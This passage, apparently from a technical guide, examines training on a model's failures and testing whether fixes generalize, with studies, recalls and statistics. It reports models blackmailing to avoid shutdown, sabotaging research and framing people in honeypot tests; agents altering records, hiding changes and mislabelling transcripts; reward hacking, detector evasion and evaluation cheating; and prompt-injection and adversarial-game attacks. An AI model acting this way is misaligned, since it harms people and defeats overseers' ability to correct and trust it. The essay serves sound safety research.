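Alibaba's Multimodal and Industrial AI Team compared equal amounts of targeted and untargeted data while building *IndustryLLM* (2026), a language model for industrial purchasing. The team generated about 113,000 questions from documents that a small model, with 2 billion weights, had already been trained on. The model answered each question at least eight times, and a judge model scored the answers. The team classed about 34,000 questions (30%) as weaknesses because the answers scored low and their main defect was wrong knowledge.

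Three copies of the model then trained on equal numbers of tokens. One saw only documents. The second also saw 25,000 questions drawn uniformly from the whole pool, with answers, and the third saw 25,000 drawn from the weaknesses. The table gives the results on 5,000 held-out questions:

| Measure | Documents only | Uniform questions | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of a reference answer | −1.8189 | −1.7417 | −1.7304 |
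| Judge's score, 0 to 5 | 2.159 | 2.206 | 2.217 |

Targeting beat uniform choice by 0.0113 on the first measure, which is based on the probability the model assigns to an answer written by a larger model. If the measure is averaged per token and uses natural logarithms, as the values suggest, targeting made each token about 1.1% more probable on average. Adding questions at all had a much larger effect. The uniform arm gained 0.0772 over documents alone and the targeted arm gained 0.0885, so targeting accounts for about 13% of the targeted arm's gain. On the judge's scale, it accounts for about 19%. Some of the gain from adding questions may come from practice with the question-and-answer format.

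In direct comparisons, the targeted model beat the uniform one 51.6% of the time. If the judge never declared a tie, the 95% interval is roughly 50.2 to 53.0%, counting only chance in which questions were selected. But the team trained each model only once and published no intervals, so it is unknown whether a second run would give the same order. The win rates also fit the scores poorly. The uniform model's scoring lead over the model trained on documents alone was four times as large as the targeted model's lead over the uniform one, yet the uniform model won only 50.9% of its comparisons with the documents-only model.

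The design may also understate the value of targeting. Because 30% of the pool counts as weaknesses, uniform sampling would have picked about 7,500 of them anyway, and the team expects the two arms to share about a fifth of their questions.

### How many test items a small gain needs

Small differences like these are easy to misread. Suppose two models take separate sets of test questions, and their true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number of questions each model needs is about

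$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For accuracies of 50% and 51%, the formula gives about 39,200 questions per model.

Many studies use 500 or 1,000 test questions. With 1,000 questions per model and a true gap of one point, the better model would score lower about one time in three. The measured gap would have to reach 4.4 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the gain at least fourfold.

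Giving both models the same questions helps because, as in McNemar's test, only the share $d$ of questions that exactly one model gets right matters. For a gap of $\delta$, the number needed is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

| True gap near 50% accuracy | Separate questions, per model | Same questions, $d$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 1,950 |
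| 5 points | 1,560 | 310 |

Two models that started from the same weights usually agree on most questions, so $d$ is small and pairing saves a lot. If their results were unrelated, $d$ would be about 50% and pairing would save nothing. Neither formula accounts for random variation between training runs, which developers can measure only by training each arm several times.

### Aim or concentration

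A targeted dataset focuses on the model's weaknesses, but it is also less varied than a random one because most of its examples are of a few kinds. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, separated the effects of these two differences in a task where models outline camouflaged animals in photographs.

The researchers sorted 4,040 unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters and measured how uncertain the model was about each cluster. They then added 1,000 generated pictures to the training data, mostly for the clusters with the highest uncertainty. One control arm got 1,000 random pictures. Others kept the same uneven split of pictures but shuffled the clusters, or reversed their order so that the easiest clusters got the most pictures. Another arm targeted the model's true errors on the test set, which no real developer could know.

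With three training runs per arm, targeting beat random choice by 0.0050, where models scored about 0.70. With eight runs, the gap shrank to 0.0024, well below the 0.0069 that the researchers required. Targeting the true errors gained 0.0008 over random choice in a three-run test. In the eight-run experiment, the reversed arm had the highest average on both tests with both model designs, though the margins could be due to chance. A classifier could tell targeted training sets from random ones, but it could do so just as well for sets that concentrated the budget on the wrong clusters.

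The experiment could detect large effects, such as the 0.0197 by which a simpler training method trailed, but it could not rule out small ones. The run-to-run standard deviation was about 0.0035, so detecting a true gap of 0.0024 with 80% power would take about 33 runs per arm. Still, the result suggests a control that most studies lack. The heating company could devote 500 messages to a few randomly chosen topics and check whether that works as well as devoting them to negation.

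### Recent comparisons that favour targeting

Other matched comparisons look better for targeting. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored models using rubrics, which list the requirements for a good answer, such as citing the right statute. They grouped 20,443 requirements in finance and law into a tree of skills and generated training examples for the weakest skills. For comparison, they generated one set of examples from randomly drawn prompts and another that targeted weaknesses found by grouping whole prompts. Each method had a budget of 1,000 examples and used the same teacher and training settings.

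The researchers tested four models on 13 benchmarks not used in the diagnosis. Targeting weak skills gave the best average in seven of the eight combinations of model and field, and roughly tied for best in the eighth. This consistency across four models makes luck a less likely explanation. However, the researchers repeated only the answering, not the training, so their error bars leave out random variation between training runs. The generator also saw descriptions of the chosen skill and its neighbours, which it didn't get in the random arm. Those descriptions might improve the examples even for skills chosen at random.

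Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, looked for patterns in a model's errors on validation data and had a larger model write training examples to address them. They compared this with AugGPT, which rewrites training examples without regard to failures, and gave both methods the same amount of synthetic data and the same number of rounds. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.2 1B with 1,000 real training examples:

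| Test | No added data | AugGPT | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science) | 52.6 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 30.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 24.2 | 45.2 | 51.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 60.4 | 59.4 | 63.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 32% is an average of relative improvements over a baseline with no added data. Most of it comes from HellaSwag, where the starting score was about what guessing among four options would give. Without HellaSwag, the average is about 5%. The targeted data improved scores by an average of 3.7 points compared with AugGPT.

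The test sets generally had 500 questions, too few to confirm any one of these gaps without a paired comparison of the models' answers. All four gaps favour the targeted system, but with 600 real examples AugGPT scored slightly higher on two of the four tests. The targeted system also used a separate model to check its data. Removing that check lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.5 points, while removing the patterns drawn from validation errors lowered it by 3.8. On ARC Challenge, removing either lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

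Liang and colleagues also found that retrieved problems worked better than random ones, but the random problems were easier. A third arm, with random problems as difficult as the retrieved ones, would show whether matching the model's weaknesses matters apart from difficulty.

### Two older experiments with human writers

Two studies from 2021 paid people to write examples that would fool a model. The models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the studies' designs help explain when targeting works.

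In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a model to fool or without one. Those with a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong. The team built three training sets of equal size. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model, the second contained a random selection of questions from the same writers, and the third contained questions from the group without a model. The researchers trained each model ten times on each training set.

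The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers for RoBERTa, trained on questions written to fool another model, BERT:

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP (also written to fool a model) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
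| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. When BERT was the model being trained, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. Training only on the questions that had fooled the model usually gave worse results than training on the random selection.

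The bonus changed what people asked. In comparable samples, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at dates. A model trained on the failures alone therefore got less practice with common questions. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions and a mislabelled question can easily look like one BERT got wrong. Mixing in the original training data narrowed the gap on many tests.

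Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, got a better result by continuing data collection for 20 rounds. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten paragraphs, which were used to train models to judge whether a statement follows from a paragraph. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements.

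Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on statements targeting the changing model reached 84.4% accuracy on a test written by experts. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. The difference was significant in a paired McNemar test, even though the targeted set had slightly fewer statements after label checks.

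Several features of the design favoured targeting. Retraining fixed old weaknesses, so the writers had to find new ones, and their statements became more varied and complex. At least three other workers checked every label. The task was also small enough to cover well, with about 700 training statements per paragraph, and the test used the same ten paragraphs. On outside tests, all the retrained models did about as well as the original. The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because neither study found a general benefit outside the kind of data the writers had targeted.

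### When targeting seems to pay

Targeting can help most when random data rarely contain the failure. About 30 in 1,000 of the heating company's messages involve negation errors, so a random 500 would include only about 15. Alibaba's uniform arm already had thousands of weakness questions, which may be why targeting added so little. In reinforcement learning, targeting also helps when random problems are so easy that the model learns nothing from them, although choosing problems by difficulty alone might work as well.

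The benefit also depends on which inputs developers want the model to handle better. If future inputs will resemble the failures, as in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, targeted data will probably help more, especially over many rounds with a fresh search each time. For a model that must handle a wide range of inputs, the results of Kaushik and colleagues are a reason to include plenty of ordinary data rather than train on the failures alone.

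More targeted data isn't always better. *Logics-STEM* reports that when failure-based examples were increased from 34,000 to 150,000, mixed with an equal number of existing ones, scores rose on two benchmarks and fell on all the others. Targeted data can also cost more. Wallace and colleagues paid about twice as much for adversarial statements as for ordinary ones, though they still judged the adversarial ones better value in the long run. At that price, the heating company should compare 500 targeted messages with 1,000 random ones.

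## Testing whether a repair holds on new cases and new tasks

A matched comparison can show that targeted data caused an improvement, but only on the tests the developers ran. To find out how far the repair extends, developers can run a series of tests, each less similar to the training data than the last.

### A ladder of tests

| What changes | Example for the heating company | What a pass shows |
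|---|---|---|
| The wording | "The boiler was broken, but it isn't any more" | The model did more than memorise the training messages |
| The case | "The leak under the sink never came back" | The repair covers other members of the failure mode |
| The format | Similar statements in transcribed phone calls | The repair does not depend on the style or layout of the training data |
| The task | Deciding whether to cancel an engineer's visit | The model learned something it can use for other purposes |
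| The opponent or environment | A tester earns a bonus for every message that fools the newest classifier | The remaining failures are hard to find with the tester's time and tools |

Each test also needs boundary examples, or a classifier could pass by answering "no action" to every negation. The developers should run the old model on the same tests, because if it already handled phone calls correctly, the repair didn't cause the new model's good score on them.

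A test's place on the ladder depends on the training data as well as the test. If the company adds 200 transcribed calls to its training data, testing the classifier on other calls covers new cases in a familiar format. A higher score on those calls wouldn't show how well the classifier would perform on an unfamiliar format.

A model that fails the wording test is more likely to fail all the others. If it has only memorised its training examples, as in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, it has no skill to apply to anything else.

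A fixed test estimates how often the model fails, but an opponent needs to find only one failure and can then repeat it. If the classifier misreads one message in 1,000, someone who tries 3,000 random messages has a 95% chance of finding an error, and someone who learns from each attempt will probably need fewer. The min-max formula behind adversarial training also includes an opponent, but that opponent can choose only from a fixed set of changes. Ordinary users can also adapt without meaning any harm. If customers notice that mentioning gas brings an engineer sooner, more of them will mention it, and the classifier will receive messages unlike those in any earlier test.

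### New cases on the road: Waymo and school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a public example of a repair that faced new cases. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that 2,000 vehicles had the driving system under investigation.

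Waymo updated its software that autumn. On 20 November, however, the Austin school district wrote that five incidents had occurred that month after the updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while pupils were arriving and leaving, and later said the company had refused.

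NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in Waymo's cars. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, every affected car already had the new software. Such an update can contain new rules, retrained models or both, so the case is relevant to testing repairs whether or not Waymo trained on its failures.

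The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, began its own inquiry. It lists incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January.

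Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the board's preliminary findings on the first of these. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

This incident had the same kind of outcome as the earlier ones, but its cause seems different, because the car did stop and then acted on wrong information from a human remote assistant. The software still played a part, since it needed to ask about a bus whose lights were flashing. A test of the driving software alone could have missed this, especially if the testers had assumed that remote assistants always answer correctly.

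In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further investigation into whether the recall had fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy in November 2025. Austin had documented 19 of its 23 incidents before the recall, so NHTSA's list is presumably longer. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

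Both sides could be right, if the first remedy failed and later changes worked. But police don't cite every violation, so a lack of citations doesn't prove that the violations stopped. The counts also don't account for how many school buses the cars met. Waymo says its cars meet thousands a week across the country, so 23 incidents in one city might be a small share of encounters, and a falling count might only mean fewer trips near schools. A more informative test would have the cars encounter many buses in varied traffic and light, with the remote assistants taking part as usual.

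### New formats and tasks: from chat to agents

A language model's tasks can change greatly after training. Developers may teach it to behave well in conversations and then use it as an agent that sends emails or runs programs without a person approving each step.

Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. The researchers think the agentic scenarios fell outside this training, so the model relied on what it had learned in pre-training, such as how AI systems behave in science fiction. When they gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more often,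 which fits this explanation.

They then compared several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They tested the repairs with honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong to reach its goal. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of honeypot: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
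|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also discusses its values and reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very similar to the tests, removed only about a third of the misbehaviour, while training on examples that also gave reasons removed most of it. To produce the examples with reasons, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be honest or to respect established rules, collected the model's answers, and deleted the instructions before training. They got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each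 dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

In the tests, the AI faces a dilemma and acts on it with tools, whereas in the advice training data the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks. A low test score after training on advice therefore shows that the repair carried over to a different format and task, while the same score after training on the test-like scenarios shows only that it works on new cases of a familiar kind. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

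However, the word "reasons" may cover several things. As a last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, even though the answers were still advice about ethical dilemmas. The content of each answer therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the experiments don't separate better reasoning from better judgment.

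Anthropic's released models show the risk of training too close to the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot scenarios, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that such training improves the score but spoils the test, because developers can no longer rely on it to detect a problem that may still be there.

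A small change of format also helped. The researchers took ordinary safety conversations and kept the users' requests the same, but added descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these conversations improved honeypot results somewhat faster than training on the plain versions alone.

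Even a score of zero applies only to the scenarios in the test. In a later round of tests in simulated workplaces, Anthropic found new kinds of misconduct by frontier models. Agents altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript.

### Why safe behaviour may carry over less well than skill

Several studies have found agents that can do new tasks but don't do them safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that poor training methods are only part of the reason. In their view, doing a task safely depends on its details in a more complicated way than simply doing it does.

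A model that has learned a drone's route to one target may be badly wrong about the route to a target a metre away. If the target is behind a building that the drone may not fly over, moving the target by a metre hardly changes the straight line to it, but the shortest safe route may switch from the left side of the building to the right.

The Lipschitz constant measures this kind of sensitivity as the largest ratio of the change in a rule's output to the change in its input. A rule with a high constant is generally harder to learn from examples, because two similar tasks can require very different actions.

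Slutzky and colleagues prove a result about a simple system whose state at each step depends linearly on its previous state, the agent's action and a random disturbance. A task here is a matrix that sets the cost of each kind of deviation from the target. For every task, control theory supplies one controller that is best under ordinary disturbances, which the paper calls unsafe, and another that is best under the worst possible ones, which it calls safe. If $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $K_{\text{safe}}$ are the rules that turn a task into these controllers, then under certain conditions

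$$\operatorname{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\;\operatorname{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

$\|A\|$ measures how strongly the state carries over from one step to the next, $\|B\|$ measures how strongly actions affect the state, and $\|R^{-1}\|$ is higher when actions are penalized less. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is high if the state carries over most strongly in the direction where actions are strongest and penalized least.

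In one of the paper's simulations, $\|B\|$ is 0.5, $\|R^{-1}\|$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, so the fraction equals $0.243/\|A\|$. If $\|A\|$ is 0.05, the safe rule is at least about 4.9 times as sensitive as the unsafe rule. If $\|A\|$ is 0.3, the fraction is 0.81, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rule is more sensitive. In the simulations, the safe rule was consistently more sensitive, even for systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

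The paper notes that the ratio can be arbitrarily large. This happens only as $\|A\|$ approaches zero, when the unsafe rule hardly responds to the task. A huge ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the safe rule is hard to learn in absolute terms.

The researchers also trained student models to imitate a safe or an unsafe teacher, and measured how far each student's actions differed from its teacher's. In one experiment, the students trained on flights of a simulated four-rotor drone to 30 targets and then flew it to 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes of space, and another had learned to withstand pushes of up to 20% of the drone's weight.

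In the other experiment, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, learned to imitate GPT-5.2 creating and updating customer records in a company's software. The safe teacher followed rules that the unsafe one did not have, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number without exactly ten digits. The researchers trained the students on 24 types of task, such as creating an account with a name and phone number, and tested them on six others.

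| Experiment | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Drone | Safe: avoids the cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | Safe: withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |

The drone errors are squared differences from the teacher's commands, relative to the size of those commands and multiplied by 10,000. On new targets, an error of 24.81 means the commands typically differed from the teacher's by about 5%, and 144.69 means about 12%. For customer records, the error is the share of actions that did not match the teacher's exactly.

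On familiar tasks, the students of safe and unsafe teachers did about equally well with customer records, and all the drone errors were tiny. The large differences appeared only on new tasks, and the researchers could see them because they kept whole tasks out of training. If they had instead set aside recorded actions at random, every task would have appeared in both the training and test data, and the students of safe teachers would have looked nearly as good as the students of unsafe ones.

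These errors measure disagreement with a teacher, not harm. The table doesn't count collisions or missing warnings, and a drone that takes a different route around a cube can still be safe. Exact matching is a particular problem for the customer records, because it marks a correct warning as wrong if the student words it differently. This mainly penalizes students of the safe teacher, since its demonstrations contain the extra warnings.

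The students also lacked information that developers could have supplied. The drone's inputs did not include the cubes' positions, and Llama's prompt did not include the safety rules. Both students had to infer this information from demonstrations, which may explain some of the extra difficulty. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation, not reinforcement learning or the repair of observed failures, and their theorem covers disturbances but not forbidden areas.

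The results are a good reason to measure skill and safety separately on new tasks. Safe behaviour can still carry over, as it did in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, which used a more capable model and training data that both showed and explained the right action.

### An opponent that adapts: Go

An opponent, unlike a new task, can adapt to the model's weaknesses. The board game Go is convenient for studying this because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. Two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program in 2024, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". With 64 visits per move, its play is already superhuman.

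Researchers trained an adversary, a program built solely to beat the Go program KataGo, that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version at 4,096 visits. The adversary was otherwise so weak that human amateurs could beat it. It won with the cyclic attack, in which KataGo formed a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and did not detect that the ring itself was in danger of capture.

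Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against such attacks:

- **Training on chosen positions.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions with ring-shaped groups, and later added more.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general ability.
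- **A different kind of network.** They trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's network, in case the old design was to blame.

The first two defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already met. After training on the chosen positions, it never lost to the original adversary. After nine rounds, it lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

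| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (chosen positions) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (chosen positions) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (more chosen positions) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
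| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Finding these weaknesses took far less compute than building the programs. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the compute that had gone into its opponent, and the gift adversary used about 6%. In one case, further training raised the original adversary's win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to 92% while changing its strategy only slightly.

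Most of these attacks belong to the failure mode that the developers had tried to repair. They differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the attacks any harder to stop, but a defence that KataGo had learned against one version often failed against the next. The training had not fixed KataGo's handling of ring-shaped groups in general.

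KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study. Rings vary in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in the state of the groups inside and outside them, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Rings are also rare when KataGo plays against itself, so it has few chances to learn about them. An adversary settles on the first one or two weaknesses that win games, so repairing those leaves the rest for the next adversary.

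The gift attack exposes a separate failure. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The developer found that the network made the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the rule applied. The rule almost never affects the result of an ordinary game, and in similar positions the same sacrifice is harmless.

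The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games at that higher setting. *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. Readers therefore learn little from a win rate unless they know how much compute each side had. Developers who test a repair against an opponent should state how long the opponent trained and how often it could query the model.

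Language model training now includes similar contests. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learns to write prompt injections, text meant to make a model follow the attacker's instructions, while the models it attacks learn to resist them. The defenders' scores on held-out attacks rose fairly steadily during training. The attacker also improved, and its later versions were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender. Some of the more complex attacks, such as inserting a fake chain of reasoning, emerged only late in training, so a test built from early attacks would have missed them.

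## Estimating the failures that remain unseen

Test results can greatly overstate how many of a model's failures have been repaired, even if every repair worked, because testers tend to find the failures that are common or easy to recognise and miss the rest. If a model failed 100 times on a test before its repair and fails 20 times afterwards, far more than a fifth of its original failures may remain.

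### What remains after perfect repairs

Suppose a random input triggers failure mode $i$ with probability $p_i$, and no input triggers more than one mode. The developers try $n$ random inputs and notice every failure. They then fully repair each mode they have seen, without breaking anything else.

A single input misses mode $i$ with probability $1-p_i$, so all $n$ inputs miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. A missed mode goes on causing failures at its old rate of $p_i$, and a repaired one causes none. Adding up the modes gives the expected failure rate after the repairs:

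$$R_n=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

The result depends heavily on how the failures are spread. Here are two systems that both fail on 1% of inputs, after 10,000 trials each:

| | System with 10 equal modes | System with 10,000 equal modes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before repair | 1% | 1% |
| Rate of each mode | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Expected failures in the trials | 100 | 100 |
| Expected number of modes repaired | 10 | 99.5 |
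| Chance of missing any given mode | 0.005% | 99% |
| Expected failure rate after repair | 0.00005% | 0.99% |

The developers of the 10,000-mode system make ten times as many repairs but remove only 1% of the failures. They would see no failures if they reran the same 10,000 inputs, but about 99 if they ran 10,000 new ones.

The 0.00005% is an average. In all but about one case in 2,200, the developers of the 10-mode system find every mode and the rate falls to zero. In the remaining cases they nearly always miss just one mode, which leaves a rate of 0.1%.

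Most real systems probably have a few common failure modes and many rare ones. Suppose half of the 1% came from five common modes and half from 5,000 rare ones. Fixing the modes found in the first 10,000 trials would roughly halve the failure rate, to about 0.495%, but fixing those found in the next 10,000 would cut it only to 0.490%.

The formula also shows which modes matter most after a test. The term $p(1-p)^n$ is largest when $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, because the test usually finds more common modes and rarer ones affect very few inputs. After 10,000 trials, the largest expected contribution comes from modes that affect about one input in 10,000, and no single mode contributes more than about 0.004 percentage points on average.

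### The Good-Turing estimate

Developers don't know the $p_i$, but they can estimate the unseen part from how often each known mode has turned up. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If the developers have collected $N$ failures, and $N_1$ modes appear exactly once among them, then

$$P(\text{next failure is of a new mode})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

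If 60 modes each appear exactly once among 1,000 failures, the next failure has about a 6% chance of being a new mode. If the model fails on 1% of inputs, the unseen modes together affect about six in 10,000 inputs.

To see why this works, let $q_i$ be the share of all failures that belong to mode $i$. The probability of seeing that mode exactly once in $N$ failures is $Nq_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$. Summing over the modes and dividing by $N$ gives

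$$\frac{\mathbb E[N_1]}{N}=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$$

This has the same form as the remaining-rate formula. It is the expected share of failures from modes still unseen after $N-1$ failures, and one more failure hardly changes that share.

The estimate would separate the two systems in the table after 100 failures from each. The 10-mode system would almost certainly have no modes seen only once, for an estimate of zero. The 10,000-mode system would have about 99, for an estimate of 99%.

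The method assumes that the failures are independent random draws and that the next one will come from the same source. Failures aren't independent if one customer sends the same complaint five times, or if they come from a search tool like SURF, which returns to whatever has worked before. The model must also stay the same, so after a repair the developers have to collect new failures before making another estimate.

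The estimate also depends on how they group failures into modes. If they split negation into separate modes for "not", "never" and "no longer", more modes will appear only once and the estimate will rise. It is also subject to sampling error. If 30 other modes appeared exactly twice, the 95% interval around the 6% is roughly 4 to 8% by a standard approximation. The estimate gives only the combined frequency of the unseen modes, not their number or severity. The 6% could come from 60 modes or 6,000, and any of them could be as serious as a missed gas leak.

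The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the judge recognises failures of every mode. If it labels every failure of some mode as a success, that mode never appears among the 1,000 failures and cannot affect the estimate.

### Faults that are hard to detect

Suppose a model has 100 faults. In each round of testing, the developers have a 90% chance of finding each of 80 easy faults and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. They repair everything they find. On average, this happens:

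| Round | Easy faults found | Hard faults found | Total found | Total remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 2 | 74 | 26 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 14.7 |

The developers find 74 faults, then 9, then about 2, and could reasonably expect to find less than one more. But about 15 remain, nearly all of them hard. The developers would find 1.5 in a fourth round and 1.3 in a fifth. In theory, that slow decline would show that more faults remain than they expected, but with such small numbers it would be difficult to distinguish from chance.

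Two teams could search independently and compare their lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by catching fish twice. Each team would find about 74 of the original 100 faults, and about 65 would be on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is $74\times74/65$, or about 84. The two lists together contain 83 faults, so the teams would conclude that they had missed only one, when they had actually missed 17. The estimate is too low because it assumes that all faults are equally easy to find.

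The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists a version of this problem among its open research questions. The problem involves reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring to get a high reward without doing the intended task. Developers correct these by fixing the training environments that allow them. In *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, AISI warns that this process probably misses the hacks that are harder to catch. It asks whether researchers can model the process mathematically, and whether models will develop increasingly complex hacks as a result.

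The calculation with 100 faults gives only part of the answer, because its hard faults never change. In reinforcement learning, the hacks that survive a round of fixes can keep earning reward and become more common. Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection.

AISI suggests building deliberately flawed benchmarks. Because researchers would know about every planted flaw, they could measure what share of the resulting hacks the usual process catches. That share would apply to accidental flaws only if those were about as hard to notice as the planted ones.

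AISI has the same difficulty in its own tests. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cybersecurity skills. A language model read the record of each run and marked actions that broke the rules. To estimate how many cases the model missed, AISI compared the model's verdicts with cases that people had identified by hand, but it still described its counts as lower bounds. This caution is justified because the cases people found are probably easier to detect than average. A monitor that catches 90% of them may catch a much smaller share of the rest.

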